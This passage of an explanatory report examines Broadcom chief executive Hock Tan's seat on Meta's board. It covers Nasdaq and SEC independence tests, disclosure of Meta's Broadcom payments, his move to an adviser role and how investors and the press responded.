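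Even with recusal, Tan would still have had some involvement in the Broadcom relationship. The audit and privacy committee also reviews Meta's financial statements, which include its spending with Broadcom, and the controls behind them. Tan, Killefer and Travis are named under the committee's report on Meta's 2025 accounts. This conflict is much weaker, since the payments are a small part of Meta's costs and outside auditors check the figures, but a director without ties to a large supplier would not have had it.

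The proxy statement gives the sum that Meta paid in 2025, describes the services and sets out the general policy, but it does not report how Meta reviewed the Broadcom deals. It does not state whether Tan stepped aside, which committee decided, whether anyone compared Broadcom's prices with a competitor's, or whether the directors approved each contract or the relationship as a whole.

Meta probably followed its policy. SEC rules require a company to identify any reportable deal for which it did not follow its own review procedure, and Meta identified none. Unless Meta broke the disclosure rules, either Tan stepped aside or the other committee decided. The absence of a disclosure does not show how thorough the review was, or whether Tan took part in discussions before stepping out for the vote.

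Meta gave more detail about another director, Kimmitt, who is senior counsel at WilmerHale, one of Meta's law firms. Meta says that he has done none of the firm's work for Meta, that WilmerHale keeps him away from it, that his pay from the firm does not depend on it, and that he has no influence over which lawyers Meta hires. For Tan, the board says only that it considered "all relevant facts and circumstances" and found that the Broadcom deals did not interfere with his independent judgment.

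The most likely explanation is that Meta could not have said the same things about Tan. A law firm can keep a lawyer off a client's work, but Broadcom could not keep its chief executive out of its dealings with one of its six largest customers, and his pay depends on sales to such customers. Meta could still have told shareholders whether he left the room when the board discussed Broadcom.

Broadcom's procedures are similar, and it disclosed even less. Its directors and officers must report potential conflicts and get approval from a board committee, a rule that presumably covered Tan's seat at Meta. In the proxy statement section on such relationships, Broadcom says only that it sometimes buys from or sells to, at arm's length and in the ordinary course of business, companies where its directors or managers hold positions. It does not name Meta there or give a sum.

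Under SEC rules, a person does not have a material interest in a deal merely because he is a director of the other company. Broadcom therefore did not have to report its sales to Meta on account of Tan, who was only a director there, but Meta had to report its purchases because he was Broadcom's chief executive.

### The case for having a supplier on the board

Meta knew what business Broadcom was in when it appointed Tan to its board, and it had sensible reasons for choosing him. Custom chips take years to develop, and a board that approves the money needs someone who can judge whether a schedule is realistic. Few people know the business as well as Tan, and most of those still working in it sell chips to Meta, compete with its suppliers or would like its business. Meta could have chosen a retired chip executive with no such ties and received more impartial advice, but that person's knowledge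 would have been going out of date.

A board seat can also ease what economists call the hold-up problem. A chip made for Meta's workloads is worth little to any other buyer, and Meta cannot easily change design partners halfway through, so each company has to trust the other not to take advantage once the work is under way. With Tan on the board, he could see for himself whether Meta was serious about MTIA, and Meta's directors could ask him in person why a chip was late. Meta may also have hoped that the seat would help it keep its priority with Broadcom, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all wanted Broadcom's engineers and its share of TSMC's capacity.

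Meta and Broadcom have opposing interests on price, but both benefit if the MTIA chips work well, because Meta will reorder them only if they do. Tan's 2025 award also partly aligns his interests with Meta's. It rewards revenue rather than profit, which gives him more reason to want large orders from Meta than a high price per chip. He could gain from a lower price if it persuaded Meta to buy many more chips.

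Meta could get most of these benefits without making Tan a director. It could hire him or someone like him for advice, and write delivery dates and penalties into the contract. The board seat added a vote, a legal duty to Meta and access to its most sensitive discussions. Tan's one vote out of fourteen hardly mattered in a company that Zuckerberg controls. The legal duty gave Meta some protection, but access to those discussions created much of the conflict.

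Recusal also worked against the reason for appointing Tan. In 2024, he could have left the room when the board discussed Broadcom's contracts and stayed for the rest of a discussion about AI infrastructure. By April 2026, Meta was planning several gigawatts of MTIA chips through 2029, connected by Broadcom's networking, so decisions about how many GPUs to buy, how large a data centre to build or how much design work to do in-house also affected Broadcom. Applying Meta's recusal rule strictly would exclude Tan from the discussions where his knowledge was most useful, while applying it loosely would let him advise the board on decisions that could be worth millions of dollars to him.

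## Could Tan have stayed on as an independent director?

Tan could probably have stayed on as an independent director for at least another year. According to published figures, Meta's payments to Broadcom were still below Nasdaq's fixed limit in April 2026, and Meta's board had just found him independent. The new agreement would probably have pushed the payments over the limit, perhaps in 2026 but more likely in 2027. Even then, he would have had to give up only his seat on the audit and privacy committee.

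### Nasdaq's 5% test

Under Nasdaq Listing Rule 5605(a)(2), a director is independent only if the board decides that the director has no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment. The director must also pass a set of tests that the board cannot waive.

The fixed test that matters most for Tan is in paragraph (D). Under it, a director is not independent if he or she is an executive officer, partner or controlling shareholder of an organisation to which the company pays more than "5% of the recipient's consolidated gross revenues for that year" or $200,000, whichever is larger. The test covers the current financial year and each of the previous three, so a director who fails it in one year is not independent for that year or the next three.

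Tan is Broadcom's chief executive, so the independence test applied to him. Meta paid Broadcom about $500.4 million in 2023, according to Meta's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024). It reportedly paid about $987 million in 2024, and it paid about $2.3 billion in 2025.

| Year | Meta's payments to Broadcom | Broadcom's revenue | Payments as share of revenue | 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $500 million | $35.8 billion | 1.4% | $1.8 billion |
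| 2024 | $987 million | $51.6 billion | 1.9% | $2.6 billion |
| 2025 | $2.3 billion | $63.9 billion | 3.6% | $3.2 billion |

Tan passed the independence test in all three years, though by a shrinking margin. Between 2023 and 2025, Broadcom's revenue grew by 78%, while Meta's payments to it grew by 360%.

The percentages are approximate because Meta's financial year is the calendar year, while Broadcom's ends around the start of November. Broadcom was growing, so its revenue for calendar 2025 would be somewhat higher than the figure in the table, and the percentage slightly lower.

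Meta's totals also include components it buys "directly and indirectly". An indirect purchase might be a Broadcom networking chip inside equipment Meta buys from another manufacturer. Nasdaq's test covers payments from the company to the director's organisation, and it is unclear whether money passing through a third company counts. If it does not, the true percentages are lower. Neither problem could have put Tan over the limit in 2025, because Meta would have had to pay Broadcom almost $900 million more.

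The 5% test is meant to measure how much a director's own company depends on its business with Meta. It is a rough measure for a company as large as Broadcom, since it allowed more than $3 billion of dealings in 2025. It also compares Meta's payments with all of Broadcom's revenue, including revenue from software that has nothing to do with Meta. Broadcom expected about $20 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2025, so Meta could have accounted for as much as 11 or 12% of that. AI revenue also determines Tan's 2025 share award, so the test probably understates how much Meta's orders mattered to him personally.

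### What Meta's board decided

The fixed tests are only a minimum, and the board also had to judge Tan's ties to Broadcom as a whole. Meta's published finding that he was independent had the same wording in 2026 as in 2024, although the yearly payments had risen by about $1.8 billion in between.

The board disclosed more about other directors. Six of them run or help to run companies that buy advertising from Meta, and Meta describes those purchases as ordinary business on its standard terms. It describes its own purchases of services from Stripe and Dropbox, whose chief executives are directors, in the same way. It does not describe its dealings with Broadcom as ordinary business or as being on standard terms. The omission is understandable, since a contract to develop custom chips could hardly be on standard terms, but it leaves shareholders without one of the usual reassurances.

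Meta also gave a percentage for WilmerHale, Robert Kimmitt's law firm, whose fees from Meta were about 5% of its revenue in 2023 and less than 4% in 2025. Kimmitt is not a partner in the firm, so the Nasdaq test would probably not have disqualified him as independent even if the fees had exceeded 5%. For Broadcom, where the test clearly did apply, Meta gave only a dollar amount, so readers have to look up Broadcom's revenue to work out the percentage.

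The finding is harder to assess because Meta published it two days after announcing the extended partnership, yet gave no figure for the new commitment in its description of the Broadcom dealings. The board may have considered the agreement and decided that it changed nothing before Tan's term ended in May, or it may have looked only at past payments.

Meta's management first suggested Tan as a director, according to the *2024 Proxy Statement*. A committee of independent directors, which had hired a search firm, then recommended him. This is a common way to find directors and does not make Tan less independent under Nasdaq's rules. But Meta's chip buyers report to management, so their bosses had helped put the head of one of its main suppliers on the board.

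The finding that Tan was independent was within the rules, and the fixed test supports it. The board's judgment is less convincing, because Tan's pay depended on AI sales and the board did not explain why this did not affect his judgment. He may well have been independent of Zuckerberg and Meta's management, which is what independence rules are mainly for, but he was not independent of Broadcom.

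### When would Meta have crossed 5%?

The limit rises with Broadcom's revenue, so the answer depends on how fast both companies' figures grow. Broadcom usually publishes its full-year results in mid-December, so the table below uses three assumed growth rates for fiscal 2026. The lowest matches the fiscal 2025 rate. The table is a calculation, not a forecast by either company.

| Broadcom's assumed growth | Revenue in fiscal 2026 | Payment at which Meta crosses 5% | Increase on Meta's 2025 payments |
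|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | $79 billion | $4.0 billion | About 70% |
| 50% | $96 billion | $4.8 billion | About 110% |
| 75% | $112 billion | $5.6 billion | About 140% |

Meta's payments to Broadcom rose by about 97% in 2024 and 133% in 2025. Another rise in that range would bring them to between $4.5 billion and $5.4 billion in 2026. They would exceed the limit if Broadcom's revenue grew by 24%, fall slightly above or below it at 50%, and stay just below it at 75%. So Tan could have lost his independent status during 2026, but this was far from certain.

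A longer projection depends on what Broadcom earns from each gigawatt of MTIA chips. Meta and Broadcom have not published a price, so it is safer to calculate how high the price would have to be to reach the 5% limit. If Broadcom reaches the $100 billion of AI revenue that Tan has talked about, and its other business stays near its fiscal 2025 level of about $44 billion, total revenue would be about $144 billion and the 5% limit about $7.2 billion.

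| MTIA capacity Meta pays for in one year | Broadcom's sales per gigawatt at which Meta crosses 5% |
|---|---|
| Half a gigawatt | $14.4 billion |
| One gigawatt | $7.2 billion |
| Two gigawatts | $3.6 billion |

A gigawatt could power at most about 830,000 MTIA 400 modules. Payments would reach the $7.2 billion limit at about $8,700 per module, or about $17,000 if half of the power went to other equipment. Leading GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Custom chips are cheaper, but Broadcom would also supply networking equipment under the same agreement. Payments for a full gigawatt within twelve months would therefore probably exceed the limit, and payments for two gigawatts almost certainly would.

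The pace of delivery matters as much as the price. If Meta spread its first gigawatt evenly over three years, Broadcom would have to earn more than $21 billion per gigawatt to exceed the same limit. But Tan's March forecast of multiple gigawatts suggests a faster rollout. Payments above 5% in 2027 would have ruled him out as an independent director until the end of 2030, a year after the agreement expires.

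The result could also depend on whether Meta pays Broadcom directly. If Meta bought finished racks from another manufacturer, which paid Broadcom for the chips, Meta's direct payments could stay below 5% even as Broadcom's sales rose sharply. Meta should report the 2026 total in its next proxy statement, because Tan was a director for part of that year.

### The stricter rule for audit committees

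As a member of the audit and privacy committee, Tan also had to meet a separate independence standard. Congress required it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC put it into effect through Rule 10A-3, which bars US exchanges from listing a company whose audit committee doesn't comply.

eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* sets two conditions, one of which is that a committee member may not be an "affiliated person" of the company. This broadly means someone who controls the company or whom it controls. A person who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares is not treated as controlling the company. Tan owned about 3,000 Meta shares, far below that limit.

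The other condition is that a member may not accept "any consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company, apart from pay for serving on the board and its committees. There is no minimum, so even a small consulting fee would break the rule.

The ban also covers indirect payments. These include fees the company pays to a member's employer if the employer provides accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services and the member is an executive officer there or holds a similar position. Broadcom sells Meta components and engineering work, neither of which is on that list.

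The SEC explained in *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003) that it had deliberately left out other commercial relationships. Some commenters wanted it to write all the independence requirements itself, but it decided to cover only the two matters Congress had named and rely on the exchanges for the rest. The result looks strange in Tan's case, because a $1,000 fee for his personal advice would have disqualified him when $2.3 billion for chips and engineering did not.

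It seems a stretch to count some of Broadcom's design work as consulting, a word the rule does not define. The SEC was concerned with professional firms that sell advice, whereas Broadcom's engineers help develop a product. Meta's board also found that every member of the committee met the SEC's standard.

The rule would have mattered much more if Tan had become Meta's adviser while staying on the committee. Any fee for the advice would have disqualified him from the committee, though he could have kept his seat by advising Meta without pay. Paying the fee to Broadcom instead would probably not have helped, because Broadcom would then have been selling consulting to Meta. Nasdaq's general definition of independence, however, allows a director up to $120,000 of such pay in any twelve-month period.

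### Why failing the tests would not have cost him his board seat

Exchange and SEC rules treat a seat on the board differently from a seat on the audit committee. The SEC has said explicitly that failing Rule 10A-3's independence test for audit committee members does not bar a director from the board. Nasdaq does not require every director to be independent, and Meta, as a controlled company, does not need a majority of independent directors.

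Meta would not have needed that exemption because of Tan. Thirteen of its fourteen directors, all but Zuckerberg, counted as independent in April 2026, so there would still have been twelve without Tan.

The exemption does not cover the audit committee, whose members must all be independent. In exceptional and limited circumstances, Nasdaq lets a board appoint one director who fails its general definition of independence to the committee for up to two years, if the director meets the SEC's rule and the company explains its reasons. Meta would have found it awkward to use this exception for the chief executive of a large supplier, because the audit committee reviews deals with insiders.

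Tan's committee had to meet further requirements because it also oversaw privacy. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, settled a case against Meta, then called Facebook, over its handling of users' data. The FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) provides for a privacy committee of independent directors. The order bases its definition of independence on the opinion of the board's nominating committee and sets no percentage limit on payments.

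Crossing 5% would therefore not automatically have barred Tan from privacy work. But Meta had combined its audit and privacy committees in June 2025, so members of the combined committee also had to meet the audit rules. Meta could have split the committees again or, more simply, replaced Tan with another director, as it did in May 2026.

Tan could thus have stayed on as a non-independent director, like Zuckerberg. He would have kept his vote and his access to board discussions but given up his seat on the committee that checks Broadcom's contracts. This would not have resolved the wider conflict over Meta's chip strategy.

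### The ban on shared directors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law, also generally bars the same person from being a director or officer of two large companies that compete. It makes exceptions when the competing sales are small, such as when they are less than 2% of either company's total sales.

The section 8 ban almost certainly did not apply to Tan, because it concerns competitors and Broadcom is Meta's supplier. Meta develops chips but uses them in its own data centres, so it does not compete with Broadcom for chip buyers. That could change if Meta began selling MTIA chips or computing capacity to outsiders on a large scale. Broadcom also works for Google, which competes with Meta in advertising, but this does not matter under section 8 because Tan is not a director or officer of Google.

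### Why, then, did he leave?

The only explanation from Meta itself is the scale of the expanded partnership. This is vague, but it fits the figures, because payments had more than quadrupled in two years and Meta had just committed to far more.

Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Meta with custom silicon through 2029* suggested that the move was probably meant to avoid a conflict of interest. This is an outsider's inference, but a reasonable one, because by April 2026 the conflict affected many more of the board's decisions.

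Another inference is that Tan left the board because the 5% limit was approaching. The timing fits, and this is compatible with Meta's stated reason because larger orders would have brought the limit closer. But Tan could have stayed on the board after crossing it. Meta might still have wanted to avoid the embarrassment. It tells shareholders that all its directors except the chief executive are independent, and it would have had to add the head of a major supplier as a second exception.

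The audit committee rule is a weaker explanation for Tan's departure from the board. Under that rule, he could have taken a paid advisory job and remained a director if he left the committee. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the rule played any part without knowing whether Meta pays him.

The yearly nomination calendar explains the timing of Tan's move better than the decision itself. If he had stood again, his next term would have run until about May 2027, well into the period when MTIA deliveries were due to grow, and leaving mid-term would have attracted more attention. That gave both sides a practical reason to act in April 2026, though this is also an inference.

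None of the rules required Tan to leave the board in May 2026, so his departure was a choice by Tan, Meta or both. He most likely left because the partnership had become so large that his conflict of interest would have constantly interfered with his work as a director, and because the end of his term was a convenient time to leave. The 5% limit may have added some urgency.

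## What changes when a director becomes an adviser?

Tan's term as a Meta director ended on 27 May 2026, when shareholders elected the other twelve directors, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on the meeting. He no longer has a board vote, a right to see board papers or a legal duty to put Meta's interests first. Most of the public reporting required because of his seat also ends, although Meta should still have to report its payments to Broadcom for one more year.

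### The two roles compared

Meta has not published the terms of Tan's advisory role, so the right-hand column describes the usual position of an outside adviser to a US company.

| | Director of Meta | Outside adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | One of fourteen on the board | None |
| Board papers | A legal right to see them | Only what Meta chooses to share |
| Legal duties to Meta | Care and loyalty | Mostly those in the contract |
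| Appointment | Shareholders vote every year | No shareholder vote |
| Trades in Meta shares | Public report within two business days | No public report |
| Pay | Published every year | Usually private |
| Employer's dealings with Meta | Published if they pass the SEC's tests | Usually private |

The vote is probably the smallest loss, because Zuckerberg controls the company. The annual election matters little for the same reason.

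The move also changes what Tan can learn about Meta. Under Delaware law, a director may inspect a company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. An adviser has no such right, so Tan can no longer expect to see Meta's budgets, acquisition plans or legal advice. But he may now learn more about its chips than he did on the board, which oversees the whole company. Someone who advises on the chip roadmap presumably has to see it, including designs and dates that Meta has not announced.

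Tan still has some legal obligations to Meta. He must keep secret what he learned as a director, and insider trading law applies to advisers who hold confidential information as well as to directors. But he no longer owes Meta the general duty of loyalty, which applied even in situations that nobody had thought to write into a contract. His duty to Broadcom has not changed. When the two companies' interests differ, he is now free to prefer Broadcom's unless his contract with Meta prevents it.

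Directors report their share trades on Form 4. One of Tan's filings, the SEC's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2025), records that he received 969 Meta shares on 15 May 2025, bringing his holding to 1,893. By April 2026 he held 2,395. The increase matches the three quarterly instalments of shares due in between, so he had apparently sold none. Outsiders cannot check an adviser's trades this way, but in Tan's case they lose little, since he must still report trades in his far larger Broadcom holding.

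The rules on pay differ more. Meta limits each director's pay to $1 million a year, or $2 million in the first year, according to its April *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). It has published no limit for advisers. Approval is also looser. A committee of independent directors approves share awards to directors, but any one member of a three-person subcommittee can approve awards to consultants. Two of the three members are Meta executives, finance chief Susan Li and chief legal officer C.J. Mahoney. If Tan counts as a consultant, either executive could approve a share award to him without anyone else's agreement, even though he heads a major Meta supplier.

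SEC rules require a company to publish the pay, including consulting fees, of everyone who was a director at any point in the year. Any fee Meta pays Tan for advice in 2026 should therefore appear in its 2027 proxy statement. Meta would not have to report fees it pays him from 2027 onwards.

### Item 404 and the 2027 proxy statement

The rule that made Meta publish its payments to Broadcom is Item 404 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's rules on what listed companies must disclose. A company has to describe a deal under Item 404(a) if all of these are true:

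- the company is taking part in the deal, or will do so;
- the amount is more than $120,000;
- a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest in it;
- the deal took place since the beginning of the company's last financial year, or is currently proposed.

The company must then name the person, explain the connection and give the approximate value of the deal. Related persons include directors, nominees, executive officers, holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and the immediate families of all these people. Advisers are not related persons unless they also belong to one of these groups.

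The disclosure applies to anyone who was a director at any time in the period it covers, even if they left before the company published its proxy statement. That period runs from the start of the last financial year to the proxy statement itself, so in April 2026 Meta described deals "since January 1, 2025". The next proxy statement should cover deals since 1 January 2026, when Tan was still a director.

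| Proxy statement | Period starts | Tan's time as a director in that period | Broadcom payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1 January 2023 | From February 2024 | Meta reported the 2023 total |
| 2026 | 1 January 2025 | All of it | Meta reported the 2025 total |
| 2027 | 1 January 2026 | Until 27 May 2026 | Meta should report the 2026 total |
| 2028 | 1 January 2027 | None | Meta need not report the 2027 total |

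Meta should report its payments to Broadcom for all of 2026, not only those made up to 27 May, because the rule depends on whether Tan was a related person at any time in the period. Meta has already applied the rule this way. In 2024 it reported a full year of payments to Broadcom for 2023, although Tan did not join the board until February 2024.

Meta can first leave out the yearly figure for 2027, when deliveries of MTIA chips are due to grow sharply, so the figure will probably disappear just as it becomes most interesting. Meta could keep publishing it voluntarily. Accounting rules also require Broadcom to report any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, but Broadcom does not have to name the customer, and Meta was still well below that level in 2025.

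Meta's internal review of its deals with Broadcom may end even sooner. Its policy on deals with insiders covers executive officers, directors, nominees, large shareholders and their families. As Meta describes it, the policy does not cover former directors or advisers. A new Broadcom contract signed after 27 May 2026 might therefore not need the audit and privacy committee's consent. The board could still choose to review a large contract, but Tan's position would no longer require a review.

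### What happened to Tan's unvested shares?

At the end of 2025, Tan held 2,105 unvested Meta RSUs. Of these, 600 came from his annual award as a director and were due to vest on 15 May 2026. The other 1,505 remained from the award he received on joining the board, which vests in sixteen quarterly instalments of about 167 shares. Both awards vest only while he is a director.

The quarterly award had nine instalments left. The February and May 2026 instalments fell due while he was still on the board, so the remaining units were:

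1,505 − (2 × 167) = 1,171

These were due in seven instalments, the last in February 2028.

Tan very probably received everything due in May. *Hock Tan*, a page on TipRanks, a website that collects reports of insiders' trades, lists a Meta share transaction of about $471,000 dated 19 May 2026. The 600 annual units and one quarterly instalment make 767 shares, which puts the price at about $614 each, a plausible figure for Meta at the time. The date also fits, because the shares were due on Friday 15 May and Tan had two business days, until Tuesday 19 May, to report them. TipRanks labels the transaction a "buy", but shares that vest are pay rather than a purchase.

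No filing since 27 May appears to show what happened to the other 1,171 units, worth about $720,000 at the same price. Under the terms of the award, they would have lapsed when he left the board. Meta could have made an exception and counted his work as an adviser towards vesting, but it didn't do this for Dina Powell McCormick, whose 2,037 unvested units it cancelled on the day she resigned as a director, even though she became an adviser that month.

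A former director does not normally have to file a report when unvested units lapse without payment, so the lack of a filing is not suspicious. Meta disclosed the cancellation of Powell McCormick's units in a footnote to its table of directors' pay, and Tan should appear in the 2027 table.

### Other people who have moved between the two roles

Powell McCormick's case is also the best evidence of what Meta may pay an adviser. She joined the board in April 2025 and resigned on 19 December. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), filed that day, did not mention an advisory role, and the later 8-K on Tan's departure did not mention his. Bloomberg's *Meta Board Member Powell McCormick Resigns After Eight Months* (2025), published the same day, cited an unnamed person who said she was considering an advisory role focused on investments and strategy. In January, Meta's *Current Report (Form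 8-K)* (2026) on her appointment as president and vice chairman, effective 12 January, confirmed that she had been an external adviser since December.

In that January filing, Meta set out her pay as an executive, including $60 million in RSUs, and mentioned that she already had an earlier award. It did not give the size of the earlier award, but a Form 4 from February, the SEC's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026), makes it possible to work it out. She received 2,024 shares on 15 February, one-sixteenth of the total:

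2,024 × 16 = 32,384 units

The award was worth nearly $21 million at $639.77, the share price on the form. It cannot be either of her other awards, because Meta had cancelled the units she held as a director and the $60 million award was not due to start vesting until May. Meta therefore probably granted it during her few weeks as an adviser.

Powell McCormick's award was about sixteen times as large as the one she had lost, and about twenty times the yearly limit on a director's pay. It vests over four years, which suggests that Meta already hoped she would stay much longer than a few weeks, so it isn't a reliable guide to what Meta usually pays for advice. But it shows that Meta can give an adviser far more than a director without announcing it. Outsiders can calculate the amount only because she became an executive officer and had to report her shares. Tan has no such obligation at Meta,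 so a similar award to him could stay private if Meta made it after 2026.

Her outside interests also differed from his. Until January 2026 she worked for BDT & MSD Partners, an advisory and investment firm, so for a few weeks she too advised Meta while working for another company. But Meta stated that she had no material interest in any deal it had to report under Item 404(a). She then left the firm to work for Meta full time, while Tan still runs Broadcom.

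Two current directors, Charles Songhurst and Patrick Collison, moved the other way. Both belonged to the Meta Advisory Group, a panel of outside advisers, before Songhurst became a director in 2024 and Collison in 2025. Appointing someone as an adviser first lets a company see how useful they are before it offers a board seat. The move also made both men more accountable, because it gave them a director's duties and reporting obligations.

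Songhurst is a technology investor and former Microsoft executive, and Meta has disclosed no purchases from a company he runs. Collison is more like Tan because he also runs one of Meta's suppliers, Stripe, which processes payments for it. But Meta buys from Stripe on standard terms and does not list those purchases among its deals with insiders. A payment processor is also much easier to replace than the designer of a chip that is halfway through development. Collison could presumably advise Meta on most of its business without affecting Stripe's sales, whereas Tan advises it on what Broadcom sells.

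### Less conflict, or fewer checks?

There is a good case that the move improved Meta's board. Its directors can now discuss Broadcom and the alternatives to it without Broadcom's chief executive in the room or reading the board papers. He has also left the committee that reviews deals with insiders, of which Broadcom's contracts were by far the largest in 2025.

Advice from a supplier is normal, too. Broadcom could hardly help design Meta's chips without discussing which ones to build next, so Tan would have taken part in some of these conversations even without the title. Meta's managers know he works for Broadcom and can ignore his advice.

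The opposite view is that Tan kept the more useful part of his influence and gave up the part that came with checks. A board tends to see a large purchase after managers and engineers have settled most of the details, while an adviser on the roadmap can take part when the choices are still open. Tan's role also covers infrastructure investments, and his 2025 share award still depends on Broadcom's AI sales.

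If some of Meta's engineers proposed taking over work that Broadcom does now, Tan as a director could have argued against the proposal when it reached the board, but he would have had a legal duty to put Meta first. As an adviser, he might hear about it months earlier and persuade them to drop it. The board would then never see the proposal, and no committee would review his part in stopping it.

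Both views seem partly correct. Removing Tan from the audit and privacy committee was a clear improvement, but he still has a conflict of interest. He now advises management instead of the board, and shareholders will see less of what Meta pays his company.

How much this matters depends a lot on whom Tan advises, and Meta has not said whom he reports to. Meta's chip engineers can recognise advice that suits Broadcom more easily than its directors can, because they know the technology and have measured their own chips against GPUs. The risk is greater if Tan speaks mainly to Zuckerberg or other senior executives, who could decide before the engineers have checked his argument.

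### Safeguards that a contract could include

A written agreement could restore some of the protection that Meta lost when Tan ceased to be a director. The most useful terms would probably be these:

- Limits on subject matter. Tan could advise on manufacturing, packaging and the technical risks of a design, but not on Meta's total budget for chips or how it divides that budget between MTIA and GPUs.
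- No role in choosing suppliers. He would take no part when Meta compares Broadcom with another design company, negotiates with Broadcom or considers bringing work in-house.
- Confidentiality walls. Meta would keep competitors' prices and its own negotiating limits away from him, and he would agree not to pass its plans to Broadcom's teams for other customers.
- Review by Meta's own engineers. They would test any recommendation that could increase Broadcom's sales and compare it with at least one alternative, and the decision would be theirs or their managers'.
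- Pay that does not depend on how much Meta buys, and a right for Meta to end the arrangement at any time.

Confidentiality walls are the hardest of these to apply to a chief executive, because Tan cannot forget what he knows about Meta when he talks to the Broadcom teams that work for Meta's rivals. A promise not to share Meta's plans would stop him from forwarding a document, but it would do less to stop something he heard at Meta from slightly changing a decision he makes at Broadcom. Meta would be safer withholding information from him than relying on his promise to keep it confidential.

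Strict limits would also make Tan less useful to Meta. If he could not discuss GPUs, budgets or other suppliers, he could say little about infrastructure investments, the second part of the role Meta announced. That would leave technical advice on chips that Broadcom is already helping to design, and Meta could get much of that advice under its existing contract. Meta needs these protections more if it wants broader advice from him.

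Meta has not disclosed any of them. It may have agreed to some in private, and would normally ask any adviser to sign at least a confidentiality agreement. It could tell shareholders which subjects are off limits to Tan, and whether it pays him, without revealing anything about its chips.

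## How did investors, the press and governance specialists respond?

Broadcom's shares rose 4.2% on 15 April 2026, the first full trading day after the announcement, and Meta's rose 1.4%. Investors learned of Tan's move and the chip deal at the same time, so their reaction to the move can't be separated from their reaction to the deal. Most news reports treated the move as a detail of the deal, and governance specialists said very little about it. The clearest objection to Tan's seat on Meta's board came in May 2025, when about one in six votes cast by shareholders other than Zuckerberg went against him.

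### Share prices

The news came out after regular trading ended on 14 April. Babu (2026), in *Hock Tan Leaves Meta Board As It Extends Custom AI Chips Deal*, reported for Reuters that Broadcom's shares rose 3.5% in after-hours trading, while Meta's barely moved. The Meta and Broadcom closing prices below come from Stock Alarm, a market data site.

| Date | Meta's close | Change | Broadcom's close | Change |
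|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April | $634.53 | +0.7% | $379.75 | +2.2% |
| 14 April | $662.49 | +4.4% | $380.78 | +0.3% |
| 15 April | $671.58 | +1.4% | $396.72 | +4.2% |
| 16 April | $676.87 | +0.8% | $398.47 | +0.4% |

Meta's 4.4% gain on 14 April came before the announcement, so the deal can't explain it unless the news had leaked. Its gain the next day was about what would be expected given the market's rise. The Nasdaq Composite rose 1.6% on 15 April and the S&P 500 rose 0.8%, according to Briefing.com's *S&P 500 notches record highs on continued mega-cap strength* (2026).

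Broadcom's shares rose 4.2% that day, while an index of chip companies rose only 0.2%. Briefing.com attributed the rise to the expanded partnership with Meta and did not mention the board. That is the most plausible explanation, though Broadcom's shares had risen by more than 4.2% on three days of the previous week. Tan's existing Broadcom shares gained about $14.5 million in value that day.

Investors' reaction to Tan's departure cannot be separated from their reaction to the deal, because they never knew about the departure without also knowing about the deal. Meta's shares rose 6.5% and Broadcom's 5.0% on 8 April, the day Tan gave Meta notice, but the public did not learn of his decision until the 14th. It is also unclear which way the departure should have moved the prices, since Broadcom's investors might have regretted losing a seat on a customer's board or welcomed the removal of an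 obstacle to larger orders. Either effect was probably tiny compared with that of an order for more than a gigawatt of chips.

### How the press described the new role

Reuters tied Tan's exit more closely to the deal than Bloomberg Law did. SiliconANGLE wrote that he had "opted" not to stand for re-election, which makes the exit sound more like his own choice. Journalists also differed on what he would do next.

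| Source | Tan's new role |
|---|---|
| Meta | "Guidance" on the chip roadmap, and helping to "shape" infrastructure investments |
| Babu, for Reuters | Advice on custom chip strategy |
| The Next Web | Advice "focused specifically" on custom chip strategy |
| SiliconANGLE | Input on custom chip strategy "only" |
| Tom's Hardware, subheading | A role that lets him "control" Meta's custom chip plans |
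| Tom's Hardware, article | Guiding the roadmap and influencing infrastructure investments |

SiliconANGLE's "only" is wrong, because Meta's announcement also covers infrastructure investments. "Control" overstates Tan's role, because nothing Meta has published gives him the power to approve or block its chip plans. The article under the subheading doesn't support the word either. It uses the milder "guide" and "influence".

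Meta had an interest in making the role sound modest, and outsiders can't check Meta's description without seeing the contract. Broadcom also has power over MTIA because it helps design the chips and arrange their manufacture, but it would have that power as a supplier even if Tan had no title at Meta. "Influence" is probably the most accurate of the words used.

Tom's Hardware also raised a conflict of interest, writing that Tan was leaving "ostensibly", and later "likely", to avoid one. Babu, The Next Web and SiliconANGLE did not mention a conflict. Tom's Hardware's explanation is hard to reconcile with the subheading. If Tan controlled Meta's chip plans, he would be deciding how much Meta bought from his own company, a far worse conflict than he had on the board.

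### The $2.3 billion figure

The first reports gave the size of the new deal in gigawatts but not the amount Meta was already paying Broadcom. Meta disclosed that figure in its proxy statement on 16 April. The Information, a technology news site, reported from the filing that Meta had paid Broadcom $2.3 billion in 2025.

Figures like this are rarely public because chip designers and their large customers usually want to keep their dealings private. Competitors and other customers could use a total to guess at prices and volumes. Meta had to publish this one only because Tan was a director.

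Meta had already disclosed its 2023 payments to Broadcom in a filing in February 2024, on the day it announced Tan's appointment to the board. Reuters covered this in a single sentence, in Deka (2024), *Meta paid about $500 million to Broadcom for components in 2023*. By 2026 the news was how fast the payments had grown. Outsiders could see that growth only because Tan had been on the board long enough for Meta to report several years of payments.

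### Glass Lewis's objection

No governance scholar, shareholder group or named financial analyst appears to have published a substantial comment on Tan's board seat or his exit. The exception among governance specialists is Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser. It sells voting recommendations to pension funds and other large investors, many of which own shares in too many companies to study every ballot themselves.

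Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025), published on 9 May 2025, recommended that shareholders withhold their votes from Tan at that month's annual meeting. Its argument ran as follows:

- Meta had paid Broadcom about $987 million in 2024, and Broadcom was a key partner in designing its AI chips.
- Business ties like these can force a director to weigh his own interests against those of shareholders. They can also distort a company's choice of supplier.
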